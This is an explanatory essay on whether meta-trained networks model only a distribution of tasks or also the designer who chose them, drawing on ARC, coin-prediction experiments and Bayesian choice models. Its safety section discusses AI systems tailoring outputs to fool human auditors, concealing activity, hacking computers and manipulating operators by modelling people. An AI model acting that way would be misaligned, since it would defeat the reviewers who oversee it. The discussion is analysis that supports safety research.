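# Modeling a distribution of tasks versus modeling the designer who chose them

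## Two explanations of where tasks come from

Machine learning systems learn from tasks that people choose for them. A *task* is one problem that a learner faces, together with its data or environment and a way of scoring the answer. A system that trains on many tasks learns which ones are likely, and this helps it with the next one. This knowledge is a *task-distribution model*, which covers how likely each task is but not why anyone chose it. In principle, a system could also learn that a person or group selected the tasks for a reason. A *designer model* represents whoever chose the tasks as an agent with goals and beliefs, and can predict which tasks that agent would choose if those goals or beliefs changed. The difference is relevant to AI safety because some researchers hope to build systems with deep knowledge of one technical domain and no knowledge of people.

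### A network that has seen only puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model is a convenient example because its training data contain only puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, trained versions of this small neural network on Sudoku, mazes and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the same unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. With 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the model solved 45% of the test puzzles in the first version of ARC and 8% in the harder second version. It beat most large language models of the time, which had more than ten thousand times as many parameters.

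The network may have learned only which puzzles are common. Some rules come up often in ARC, such as objects falling or patterns being completed by symmetry. Training pushes the parameters toward these common rules until two or three examples are enough to pick out the right rule.

Another explanation is that people choose the tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced ARC to test fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through an unfamiliar problem, and most of its puzzles were not generated by a program. For the second version, described in *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) wanted puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved some part of it within two attempts. They also compared the remaining puzzles with one another and removed overlaps, meaning pairs that a single program would probably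 have solved. A network that had learned all this would represent the puzzles as something that someone sets to test a skill. It could predict that a new puzzle's rule would be one that an ordinary person can find in minutes and that does not repeat an earlier one.

Nothing in the Tiny Recursive Model's known results requires us to assume that it models the designer of its puzzles. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a public copy of the network, which receives an identification code with every puzzle. It solved 40% of 400 puzzles with the correct codes, but none when they blanked the codes or replaced them with random ones and left the grids unchanged. They suggest that the code works as a key to a small stored program for that puzzle, though they did not look inside the network to check. They do not think it had memorized the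 answers. Looking up a program by its puzzle's code would not require a model of the designer.

### Priors, losses and graders

The *task distribution* is the set of probabilities with which different tasks turn up. A learner's estimate of those probabilities, before it has looked at the task in hand, is its *prior*. Once it has seen some data from the task it can revise the prior into a *posterior*, using Bayes' rule:

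P(task | data) ∝ P(data | task) × P(task)

Suppose a solver's prior gives "reflect the grid" a probability of 0.3 and "rotate it by half a turn" 0.1, and the first example pair fits only these two rules. The posterior keeps the three-to-one ratio, so reflection now has a probability of 0.75 and rotation 0.25. If the next pair fits only rotation, the probability of rotation rises to 1.

*Log loss* is the standard penalty for a prediction: minus the logarithm of the probability the system gave to what happened. Giving the correct color of a cell a probability of one half results in a loss of 1 bit, one quarter in 2 bits, and one in zero. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the Tiny Recursive Model on this penalty, also called cross-entropy. Log loss depends only on the probabilities, not on how the learner arrived at them, so a designer model can lower it only by improving the predictions. It is also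 the usual penalty in *meta-training*, which means training one system across many tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one from a few observations. Meta-training tends to produce something close to Bayes' rule without anyone programming it in.

The *designer* is the person or group who chooses the tasks, the curriculum or the rewards for a purpose. The *grader* is the process that scores the output, and it may reward something other than what the designer wants, as happened with ARC. ARC's grader compares grids and passes an answer only if every cell matches. Chollet and colleagues later found that 49% of the hidden puzzles in the first competition, in 2020, had been solved by at least one team, mostly through brute-force search over candidate programs. Those answers received full marks, but the designers regarded puzzles that can be solved this way as useless for measuring progress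 toward general intelligence, and they wrote the second version to resist such search.

### A list, a generator or an agent

A system can learn where its tasks come from in several senses. It may learn a list of its training tasks, so that its prior gives every other task a probability of zero. It may learn the generator, the process that produces tasks of that sort, and so give sensible probabilities to tasks it wasn't trained on. Or it may learn that an agent chose these tasks from a larger set of available tasks, the *task pool*, because they served some purpose.

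Artificial tasks show the difference between learning a list of tasks and learning the process that generated them most clearly, because the researchers know both exactly. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict outputs from noisy examples. Each task was defined by a hidden set of eight weights. The researchers drew a fixed number of these sets from a bell curve and trained the network only on those. With up to about 64 sets, the network's predictions matched a Bayesian calculation that treats those sets as the only possible ones, and it did very well on them but badly on new draws. As the number of sets grew, its predictions moved away from that calculation. Beyond a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 sets,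 more training data brought the network closer to ridge regression, the optimal method for anyone who knows the bell curve but has no list of sets. The network could then solve new tasks about as well as possible, though it did slightly worse on the training tasks than the calculation based on the list would have.

The two kinds of knowledge can also depend on different circuits in a network. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from random Markov chains, processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. When there were few chains, the network formed a circuit that identifies which chain produced the sequence and retrieves its stored probabilities. When there were many, it formed a circuit that looks up what followed earlier appearances of the current symbol. Identifying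 a known chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating an unknown one, but the network has to store every chain. With an intermediate number of chains, the network learned the general method of estimating from the sequence, then switched to retrieving stored chains with further training.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that the effect does not require a transformer. It attributes much of the effect to the tasks themselves, because the statistics of a larger set of tasks are closer to those of the distribution they were drawn from. More varied data can therefore move a system from modeling the list of training tasks to modeling the distribution that generated them. It is less clear what would lead a system to model an agent who chose the tasks. These experiments cannot show this because a random number generator drew the tasks, so a network that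 has learned the bell curve has learned everything there is to know about their origin.

With ARC there is something left over. Write *g* for a designer's goal and *b* for the designer's beliefs. A designer model supplies the probability of each task given *g* and *b*, and averages over the goals and beliefs it considers plausible:

P(task) = Σ P(task | g, b) × P(g, b)

The left-hand side is an ordinary task distribution. A generator model could match its probabilities exactly without representing purpose at all. For example, a network could learn the effect of weeding out overlaps as a bare regularity, "rules do not recur", much as a card player learns that a dealt card will not come up again before the next shuffle. The two models make different predictions when *g* or *b* changes.

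For the ARC team, *b* has kept changing because machines have kept improving. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third version, reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 to solve one from the second. The third version replaced static grids with small games that come without instructions. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models with well-designed supporting software had saturated the public games by October 2026, and it proposes what the next benchmarks should test. A model of people who want problems that machines cannot yet solve would at least predict the direction of these changes, which a frequency table of the 2019 puzzles would not.

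Philosophers call this way of predicting the *intentional stance*, a term from Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered how one might predict the moves of a chess computer. One could trace the currents through its circuits (the *physical stance*) or follow its program and assume that it runs as built (the *design stance*). Both are impractical against a good chess machine, so a human opponent asks which move would be most rational, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the machine has. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described the general method, which is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Adopting the stance is a practical decision and requires no view about what the thing is made of. Dennett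 also held that anything whose behavior this method predicts reliably and extensively really is a believer, a criterion that others have since tried to turn into formal tests of agency.

A trained system that uses a designer model to make predictions takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance toward its designers. Dennett's design stance is different, despite its name. Someone taking it predicts when an alarm clock will ring from what the clock is for, without considering the clockmaker. Dennett himself pointed out a weakness of the intentional stance, which is that it assumes the target makes no mistakes. For example, a few of the example pairs in ARC-AGI-2 contained stray wrong cells. A solver that treated every cell as a deliberate clue would have looked for a rule that did not exist, whereas the human testers ignored the wrong cells.

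### Reasons to leave people out

The distinction matters mainly because some researchers see value in AI systems that are ignorant of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) observed that nearly all practical research on safe AI went into systems that learn what humans prefer or approve of, and they asked for more work on systems that don't model humans. A *restricted system* is an AI system built to work in one domain, such as theorem proving, without models of humans or of itself.

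Much of Kumar and Garrabrant's argument concerns audits. Suppose an AI system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and engineers review the design before anyone builds it. If the system has learned only about transit, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it has also learned what people approve of, the design may look good because it suits the reviewers. The mutual information between the system's output and the reviewers' judgment is then higher, so the audit is less independent. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past exams instead of the subject. They admit that leaving out human models does not entirely remove the problem, since engineers who keep rejecting bad-looking designs and repairing the system will gradually favor versions whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker, because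 it acts once per round of repairs rather than constantly inside the system.

Kumar and Garrabrant also consider what happens if something has gone wrong. A faulty system might conceal its activity, break into other computers or manipulate its operators. Each of these is much easier with a good psychological model of the people involved, because the system can use it to predict the mistakes they will make and the loopholes they will miss. If a programming error reverses the sign of the objective, the result is probably less terrible when the objective was solving puzzles than when it was satisfying human preferences. Two further worries are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be capable of suffering, and a system that models agents might develop agent-like parts of its own, though Kumar and Garrabrant expect this second effect to be small.

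A model of the designer seems to be the most troublesome model of a human for a system to have, because the people who set the tasks often also check the results. A system that has inferred what its designers are testing for has therefore also learned something about what its auditors will look at.

Kumar and Garrabrant say that they do not intend their arguments to be decisive. They concede that it is hard to see how to put a system to good use if it has no grasp of what people want. They also concede that human oversight of a system's reasoning is a safeguard, and that close oversight would tend to teach the system about its overseers. Their point about what they call implicit human models bears most directly on the Tiny Recursive Model. They write that even tasks that seem to have nothing to do with people leak a little information about the human motives behind them, and they give abstract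 puzzles as an example.

Sudoku offers an example of such a leak. One measure of a puzzle's difficulty is the number of backtracks, the guesses that a solving program has to undo. Wang and colleagues (2025) compiled a large set for *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, much of it from puzzles that enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard, and it averages 22 backtracks per puzzle. A recent collection of handmade puzzles averages 0.45. A count of backtracks would therefore be a useful clue to whether someone composed a puzzle by hand, even though nothing in the grid refers to a person. Whether a puzzle was handmade is a fact about how it came to be, so a generator model can include it. Concluding from a low count that somebody meant people to solve the puzzles by logic takes a further inference.

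Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training on environments that a program generates, which they think is much less likely to produce human models than training on human text and video. Most ARC tasks don't have this advantage because people designed them by hand. Even with a program, there is still a designer, since somebody has to decide what the program generates.

It is unclear how much a restricted system could infer from such traces. The answer depends on what a designer model adds if a task-distribution model can already match the frequencies of the tasks, and on how much inference, data and capacity a designer model requires. It also depends on whether developers can keep the system from forming a designer model as it becomes more capable, whether by hiding information about humans or by some other means.

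## How a trained system learns a prior over tasks

A network that trains on many tasks acquires a prior over them without anyone writing one down. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) begin their explanation of this in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* with a number puzzle. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 with 5, but 29 also fits, because the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 29 for t = 1 to 5. People choose 5 because simple rules seemed more likely to them before they looked at the data. A meta-trained network gets its version of this preference from the tasks in its training.

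### One round of meta-training

Coins make the simplest tasks. Each coin has a *bias*, the probability that it lands heads, and the learner has to predict its tosses. A round of meta-training goes like this:

1. The network's memory returns to a fixed starting state.
2. A program draws a task from the task distribution. Here that means drawing a bias, which the network never receives.
3. The program tosses the coin, say, ten times. Before each toss the network gives a probability of heads, and afterward it receives the result and updates its memory.
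4. The program adds up the log loss over the ten tosses.
5. After a batch of such sequences, the training algorithm changes the weights (the network's parameters) slightly, in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

The weights stay fixed after training, so the network can adapt to a new coin only through its memory, which in a transformer is the sequence so far. The weights therefore hold what the coins have in common, and the memory holds what the tosses have shown about the current coin. The network learns to use the tosses only because the program hides the coin's bias. If the network received the bias as an input, it could repeat it as its prediction and would never have to learn anything from the tosses.

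### Why the best predictor is a mixture

Let q(data) be the probability that the network gives to a whole sequence, which is the product of the probabilities it gave to each result. The expected loss is

L(q) = Σ P(task) Σ P(data | task) × [−log q(data)]

where the first sum runs over tasks and the second over possible sequences. Since the network never receives the task, q is the same function for every task, and summing over the tasks first gives

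L(q) = −Σ P(data) × log q(data), where P(data) = Σ P(task) × P(data | task)

P(data) is the *Bayesian mixture*, the average of what all the tasks predict, with each task counted in proportion to its prior probability. Compare the network with a predictor that uses the mixture itself. The network's expected loss is higher by

L(q) − L(P) = Σ P(data) × log [P(data) / q(data)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q and P are identical. The mixture is therefore the only predictor that minimizes expected loss.

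An average over all tasks may sound too rigid to adapt to a new coin. But dividing the mixture's probability for "past and next result" by its probability for the past alone gives

P(next | past) = Σ P(task | past) × P(next | task, past)

where P(task | past) is proportional to P(past | task) × P(task). Tasks that predicted the past well count for more in the next prediction. No step of the training applies Bayes' rule. As Ortega and colleagues point out, the rule is already at work in the samples. Given the past and no knowledge of the task, the next result follows exactly this distribution, so a network that learns to match the results also learns to match the Bayesian prediction.

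The prior also determines how much extra loss an unusual task can cause. The mixture assigns the data a probability of at least P(task) × P(data | task), because that product is one of the terms in its sum. Its total loss can therefore exceed that of a predictor given the task from the start by at most −log P(task). For a task with a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, the extra loss is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence, while a task with a prior of zero has no such limit.

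The predictor described so far is an ideal. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) give two conditions for a real network to reach it. Some setting of the weights must be able to represent the mixture, and training must find that setting. They also prove that a model without memory generally cannot match the mixture, whatever its size, because the right prediction depends on what came before.

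### Two coin predictors

Suppose first that the biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mixture then predicts heads with probability (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). After three heads in four tosses, this *uniform predictor* gives heads a probability of 4/6, or about 0.67.

Now suppose that the designer uses only coins with biases of 0.1 and 0.9, equally often. The same four tosses have a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 with the 0.9 coin and 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009 with the 0.1 coin, a ratio of 81 to 1. The probability of heads on the next toss is

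(81/82) × 0.9 + (1/82) × 0.1 = 73/82 ≈ 0.89

This *two-bias predictor* reflects a habit of the designer but doesn't model the designer. Perhaps the designer wanted coins that a learner can tell apart within a few tosses, and would switch to biases of 0.4 and 0.6 if learners found the exercise too easy. A designer model might predict that change, whereas the two-bias predictor could adapt only through further training on the new coins.

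The prior also determines how much information about the past a network has to store. A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of the past that allows predictions as good as the full record would. For the uniform predictor, the numbers of heads and tails are sufficient. Twenty tosses can produce 1,048,576 different sequences but only 21 different head counts. The two-bias predictor needs only the difference between heads and tails, because the odds between its two coins are 9 to the power of (heads − tails). It gives heads a probability of 0.89 after either two heads in a row or three heads and one tail, whereas the uniform predictor gives 0.75 after the first sequence and 0.67 after the second.

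Ortega and colleagues tested whether a network would learn to summarize coin flips by their counts of heads and tails. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, on flips of coins with unknown biases. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, they found a grid much like the theoretical grid of head and tail counts.

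A prior that fits the designer's habit gives worse predictions when a task departs from that habit. If someone gives the two-bias predictor a fair coin, the lead of heads over tails drifts up and down, and the predictor swings between assigning high probability to heads and to tails. Whenever heads leads by two, its expected log loss on the next flip is about 1.7 bits, compared with 1 bit for always predicting 0.5.

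Habits can also vary between designers, and a network can learn to recognize them from examples. Most research on meta-learning leaves the prior implicit in the weights. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) instead gives the network additional datasets that come from the same prior as the current task. Suppose a network has trained on coins from two equally common sorts of designer, one that spreads the biases evenly and one that uses only 0.1 and 0.9. It then receives ten tosses from each of two earlier coins by the current designer, with nine heads from one coin and one head from the other. These results are about 4.5 times as likely if the designer has the two-bias habit. After three heads in four tosses of a new coin, the probability of the two-bias habit is 0.77, and the best prediction for the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.84. The network has used this designer's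 earlier choices to infer a distribution over biases, but it has not inferred any goal or belief behind those choices.

### What trained networks compute

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 kinds of task for which the exact Bayesian solution is known. Ten involved predicting coin flips, rolls of three-sided dice or one of two kinds of continuous quantity. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying both against playing the one that looks better. Every episode lasted 20 steps. The researchers trained ten recurrent networks on each kind of task and compared them with the Bayes-optimal agent over 500 episodes. They measured the divergence between predictions, or the difference in reward for the bandits, and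 found the trained networks virtually indistinguishable from the optimal agents.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with those of the optimal Bayesian agent, because good predictions alone do not show that the two work alike inside. Each network's state had 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandit tasks, whereas the optimal agent needs only two to four. When they reduced each network's state to as many dimensions as the optimal agent uses, those dimensions captured between 88% and 97% of the variation in trained networks and between 93% and 98% in untrained ones, so this result is not strong evidence that training had produced a compact summary.

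Their more informative test uses the idea of *simulation* from computer science. They trained a small network to translate one agent's states into the other's, then checked whether the second agent produced the right outputs from the translated states. Translation from the network to the optimal agent worked very well, but translation from the optimal agent to the network produced noticeable errors on some tasks. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep more information than they need. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead the optimal agent to the same state, but a network may store them differently, and a translator can't recover that difference from the optimal agent's single state. Log loss penalizes bad predictions but not surplus memory. This evidence supports the claim that these networks carry the statistics Bayesian prediction requires, but it does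 not show that they carry nothing else.

Genewein and colleagues also tested sequences in which the coin's bias changes at unannounced moments. Exact Bayesian prediction is harder here and needs elaborate algorithms, because it has to consider many possible ways of dividing the sequence into segments. On sequences of 256 tosses, the best-trained recurrent networks and transformers predicted almost as well as these algorithms, with the plainest recurrent network slightly behind on one type of data. When all segments had the same length, the networks learned the schedule and predicted every change perfectly. A schedule is something a designer decides, and the networks learned it as a regularity in time. When the researchers tested networks on segment lengths from a different distribution, optimal performance was no longer guaranteed. Networks trained on one of the priors then performed about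 as well as the exact algorithm with the same mistaken assumptions.

These comparisons judge a network mainly by its predictions, which can hide differences in the prior. Before the first toss, for example, the uniform predictor and the two-bias predictor both give heads a probability of one half. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) makes the related point that a good average loss does not establish that a network behaves in a Bayesian way. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recover the prior more directly. They let a trained transformer generate many long sequences from an empty prompt and record the share of heads in each. The distribution of these shares is the network's prior. Starting from a prompt that contains some results gives the posterior instead. For a transformer trained on coins with evenly spread biases, both distributions closely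 matched the exact answers. After a prompt of 5 heads and 27 tails, for instance, the recovered distribution followed the correct posterior, whose mean is about 0.18.

With a two-bias predictor, the same method should produce sequences with about 10% heads half the time and about 90% heads the other half. An investigator would learn which coins the designer had used, but not why the designer chose them.

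### The list or the generator

In the coin example, we assumed that the network learns the true task distribution. But training uses a finite number of tasks, so the network may learn either the list of those tasks or the generator that produced them. If a program draws two biases uniformly between 0 and 1, gets 0.1 and 0.9, and trains a network only on those, the *list predictor* is the two-bias predictor and the *generator predictor* is the uniform predictor.

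Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers move from the list to the generator once the number of regression tasks passes a threshold. They called the result non-Bayesian because the list predictor has the lowest loss on the training tasks and networks above the threshold did not match it. To test more mundane explanations, they trained a smaller network, whose threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for four times as long, and the threshold did not move. They also considered whether the network simply stores a blurred list because it can't remember that many tasks precisely. They built a predictor that replaces each task with a small cloud of the best possible width, and the network still did better than this predictor on new tasks.

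The threshold depends on the network and on the tasks. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it. Adding layers or width raised it in the smaller network. The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension of the regression problem doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. This is slow compared with the number of examples needed to cover the space of possible tasks, which grows exponentially with the dimension.

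Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold by treating training itself as a Bayesian choice between the list and the generator. They studied transformers on regression, on classification and on drawing balls from urns, which is the coin problem with more than two outcomes. In their account, a network's prediction is a weighted average of the two predictors, and the weights depend on

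log odds (list : generator) = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the list predictor's average loss is on the training tasks, and ΔC is how much more complex the list predictor is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity from the compressed size of the code and data each predictor needs, adjusted by an exponent β. The list grows with every task, while the generator stays the same size.

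Early in training, the network has seen little data, so it uses the generator, which is simpler than the list. As training continues, the evidence for the list grows, though more slowly than the amount of data. With a moderate number of tasks, the network generalizes at first and later switches to the list. With very many tasks, the list is long and hardly improves the predictions, because it covers nearly everything the generator could produce. The switch then comes extremely late, so an apparent threshold in the number of tasks may only reflect when the experimenters stopped training.

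Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers (α, β and γ) for each setting and could then predict the transformers' outputs throughout training, including under conditions not used in the fit. The predictions explained 97% of the variance in regression, agreed with the network 92% of the time in classification and had a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. The fit is impressive for so simple a formula, but the tasks were chosen so that only two predictors matter. Wurgaft and colleagues also regard their link between compressed size and complexity for a transformer as a crucial limitation. A designer model would have to compete with these two predictors on its own fit and complexity.

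Researchers disagree about what happens when there are very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues reported that above the threshold, more training only brings the network closer to the generator, but Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift toward the list even there. Gibson and colleagues, who worked with Markov chains, found evidence for two thresholds. Below the lower one, the circuit for recognizing stored chains forms faster than the circuit for estimating new ones. Between the two, the network generalizes before it memorizes, and this period lengthens steeply as the number of chains approaches the upper threshold. Above that, they expect the network to keep generalizing indefinitely, because it lacks the capacity to store and retrieve the chains reliably. These results may be compatible if the drift occurs only in networks with room for the whole list and can be too slow for most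 experiments to detect.

Theoretical work from autumn 2026 supports the general sequence. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyzes a model in which documents come from a mixture of topics. Above a certain number of topics, the general solution appears first and then gives way to one specialized to the training topics. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

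Real training data are also uneven, with some tasks far more common than others. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reproduces this by training a transformer on three frequent tasks and a pool of rare ones that together make up a tenth of the training. The network can memorize a small pool, but in a large pool each task appears too seldom to memorize, so the network has to develop a general method for the rare tasks. One network can then store a short list of familiar tasks and use the general method for everything else.

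Systems with more capacity seem more likely to memorize the list of training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more, which their formula represents as a smaller penalty for complexity. A larger restricted system trained on the same tasks might therefore retain more detail about which tasks its designers picked. A system able to interpret these details could use them as clues to the designers' purposes, but a list predictor uses them only to recognize a task when it recurs.

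### Tasks outside the prior

If the prior probability of a task is zero, Bayes' rule leaves the posterior at zero whatever the data. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) used this to work out what prompts can and can't do in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. In *prompt tuning*, an algorithm searches for a short input to place before the data so that a network with fixed weights performs better on a target task. In Bayesian terms, a prompt is evidence about which task the network faces.

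Researchers trained a transformer and a recurrent network on tosses of coins whose biases, or probabilities of heads, were evenly spread. They first tried to prompt the networks to predict a single coin with a bias of 0.2. In theory, a long enough run of tosses with 20% heads would work, because the posterior would narrow to that bias. Six tosses are too few. After one head in six, for example, the uniform predictor gives heads a probability of 0.25, and a few more tosses could easily change that estimate. The networks made optimal predictions after a prompt of six *soft tokens*, which are lists of numbers that correspond to no real toss, but not after any sequence of six real tosses.

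The researchers then chose a target that looks no harder, in which each sequence came from a coin with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Both coins lie well within the training distribution, yet no prompt produced optimal predictions, and lengthening the soft prompt from 6 tokens to 25 did not help. A learner that starts with a uniform prior over biases will have a posterior with a single peak after any series of tosses, but this target requires two peaks. Fine-tuning succeeded, whether it adjusted all the weights or, in the transformer, only a small set of added parameters. It can replace the prior that earlier training left in the weights, which a prompt can only select from.

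The limit is less strict than it sounds. Genewein and colleagues show that a long enough prompt could make an ideal predictor match any computable distribution, if its prior covers every computable process. Soft tokens also drew fairly good predictions from an untrained transformer, which the Bayesian theory does not explain. Nobody can write down the training distribution of a large language model, so it is hard to say which tasks have a prior of zero.

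It is hard to tell when a network has generalized beyond its training. Raventós and colleagues tested theirs on regression tasks that were not in the training set but came from the same Gaussian distribution. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified transformer and attributes its apparent success outside the training distribution to the subspaces, or sets of directions, that the training tasks span. A new task can still be a combination of directions that the training covered.

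Meta-learning can happen even when nobody has divided the data into tasks. Ortega and colleagues consider a system that keeps learning from one long stream of data. Because it has finitely many memory states, at least one must keep recurring, and the stretches of data between its recurrences serve as separate tasks. The system learns a prior over tasks that no one chose. They warn that developers cannot easily control what such a system learns, and they describe the undesirable behavior that could result as an open problem in AI safety.

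## What a model of a purposeful designer adds

A network that trains on coins with biases of 0.1 and 0.9 learns which biases its designer tends to choose, but not why. To represent the reason, it would need a model of how goals lead to choices. Research on learning human preferences often treats a person as a *noisy chooser*, who tends to pick better options but sometimes picks worse ones.

### The designer as a noisy chooser

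Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use one formula to interpret many kinds of human behavior, from demonstrating a task to switching off a robot. For a designer with goal *g*, beliefs *b* and a pool of available tasks *O*, it becomes

P(task | g, b, O) = exp(β × V(task)) / Σ exp(β × V(other))

where the sum runs over every task in the pool. V(task) is the value of the task to the goal, as the designer judges it. The number β measures how reliably the designer picks the better option. If β is zero, the designer chooses at random, and as β grows, the designer almost always chooses the best task. Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from a chooser who settles for options that are good enough. If we know only how far the choices fall short of the best one on average, this distribution adds the fewest further assumptions.

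The designer's beliefs matter because a task has value only through its effects. In the original formula, a *grounding function* maps each option to the robot behavior that follows from it. For example, if a person can switch a robot off or let it carry on, the function maps switching it off to the robot staying where it is. A designer's options are tasks, and a task's effects depend on the learner, so its value depends on what the designer thinks the learner can do.

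Suppose a designer sets easy, medium and hard puzzles for a novice. An observer thinks the designer is equally likely to want to encourage the novice or to test the novice's skill. An easy puzzle is worth one unit more than the others if the goal is encouragement, and a medium puzzle is worth one unit more if the goal is testing. If β is ln 2, one extra unit of value doubles a puzzle's probability relative to the others. The designer then sets the most valuable kind of puzzle for the goal half the time and each of the other two kinds a quarter of the time. Averaging over the two goals gives 37.5% easy, 37.5% medium and 25% hard. A network could store these three numbers without representing either goal.

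The same holds for a whole series of tasks:

P(tasks) = Σ P(g, b, O) × P(task 1 | g, b, O) × P(task 2 | g, b, O) × …

After one easy puzzle, the probability that the designer wants to encourage the novice rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the probability that the next puzzle is easy rises from 37.5% to about 42%. A task-distribution model can make the same update if it stores two unlabeled sets of puzzle frequencies. The two models then have the same log loss on every series of puzzles, so training accuracy is no reason to prefer the designer model.

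### Where the two models disagree

The predictions differ once something changes in the designer's situation. In the puzzle example, the designer model predicts:

| What changes | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| The designer learns that the novice has become an expert | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| The designer now cares only about encouragement | 50% | 25% | 25% |
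| Hard puzzles become more expensive, which lowers their value by one unit | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| The designer runs out of medium puzzles | 58% | 0% | 42% |

(For an expert, the most useful puzzle for testing is a hard one. An encouraging designer still prefers easy ones.)

The task-distribution model still predicts 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% after most of these changes, because nothing in it connects the news to the frequencies. But when the medium puzzles run out, it can rescale the other two numbers to 60% and 40%, which is close to the designer model's prediction. Some changes therefore hardly distinguish the two models.

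If the training data include many learners who improved, a task-distribution model can learn that hard puzzles become more common after an improvement, without representing what the designer wants. The two models' predictions are certain to differ only for changes that the data did not cover.

The designer model can go wrong if it assumes the wrong pool of options. A designer who never sets medium puzzles may dislike them or may not have any. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who assumes the wrong options may draw worse conclusions about the goal, and this also limits what the observer can learn from chosen examples. Different combinations of goals and reasoning can also produce identical choices.

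### Describing a process as a device or as an agent

An observer who sees only behavior needs some way of deciding whether to assume a purpose at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's stances into a Bayesian comparison. A *device* description maps a system's inputs directly to its outputs. An *agent* description names a goal and derives the outputs from it. The observer averages over many descriptions of each sort, in proportion to their prior weights *w*:

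M_device = Σ w(d) × P(actions | observations, device d)

M_agent = Σ w(u) × P(actions | observations, agent with goal u)

If the observer starts with even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is M_agent / (M_device + M_agent).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device reacts to its last move and to what is in front of it, which makes 24 possible situations. It can respond to each by moving in any of four directions, so there are about 280 trillion fixed rules. The device mixture also allows for random deviations and learns the usual response to each situation from the trajectory. An agent tries to reach one of the four balloons. It makes one of the best moves toward that balloon with some fixed probability and otherwise makes a worse one, and the agent mixture averages over this probability.

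The table gives the negative log likelihood of each trajectory, using natural logarithms. This is the description's total log loss, so lower is better.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 |
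| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |
| Changing goal on the way, agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Changing goal on the way, agents may not switch | 64.49 | 92.14 |

When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the difference is 6.85, so the odds are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, in favor of an agent. The device description has to learn the response to each new situation separately, while the agent description mainly has to identify one of four goals. For the circles, the odds are more than 200 million to 1 in favor of a device. The agent description does worse here than guessing uniformly among the four directions, which would give a loss of 25 × ln 4, or about 34.7.

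The case in which the goal changes is the most relevant to designers, who often revise their plans. The triangle first heads for one balloon and then turns toward another. If the observer assumes that an agent never changes its goal, the trajectory looks very inefficient and the device description wins by 27.7. Orseau and colleagues also tried a *switching prior*, which gives an agent a probability of 1/(t + 1) of changing its goal at step t. The agent description then wins by 34.2. A designer model with a single fixed goal could likewise lose to a simple record of habits when the designer changes plans.

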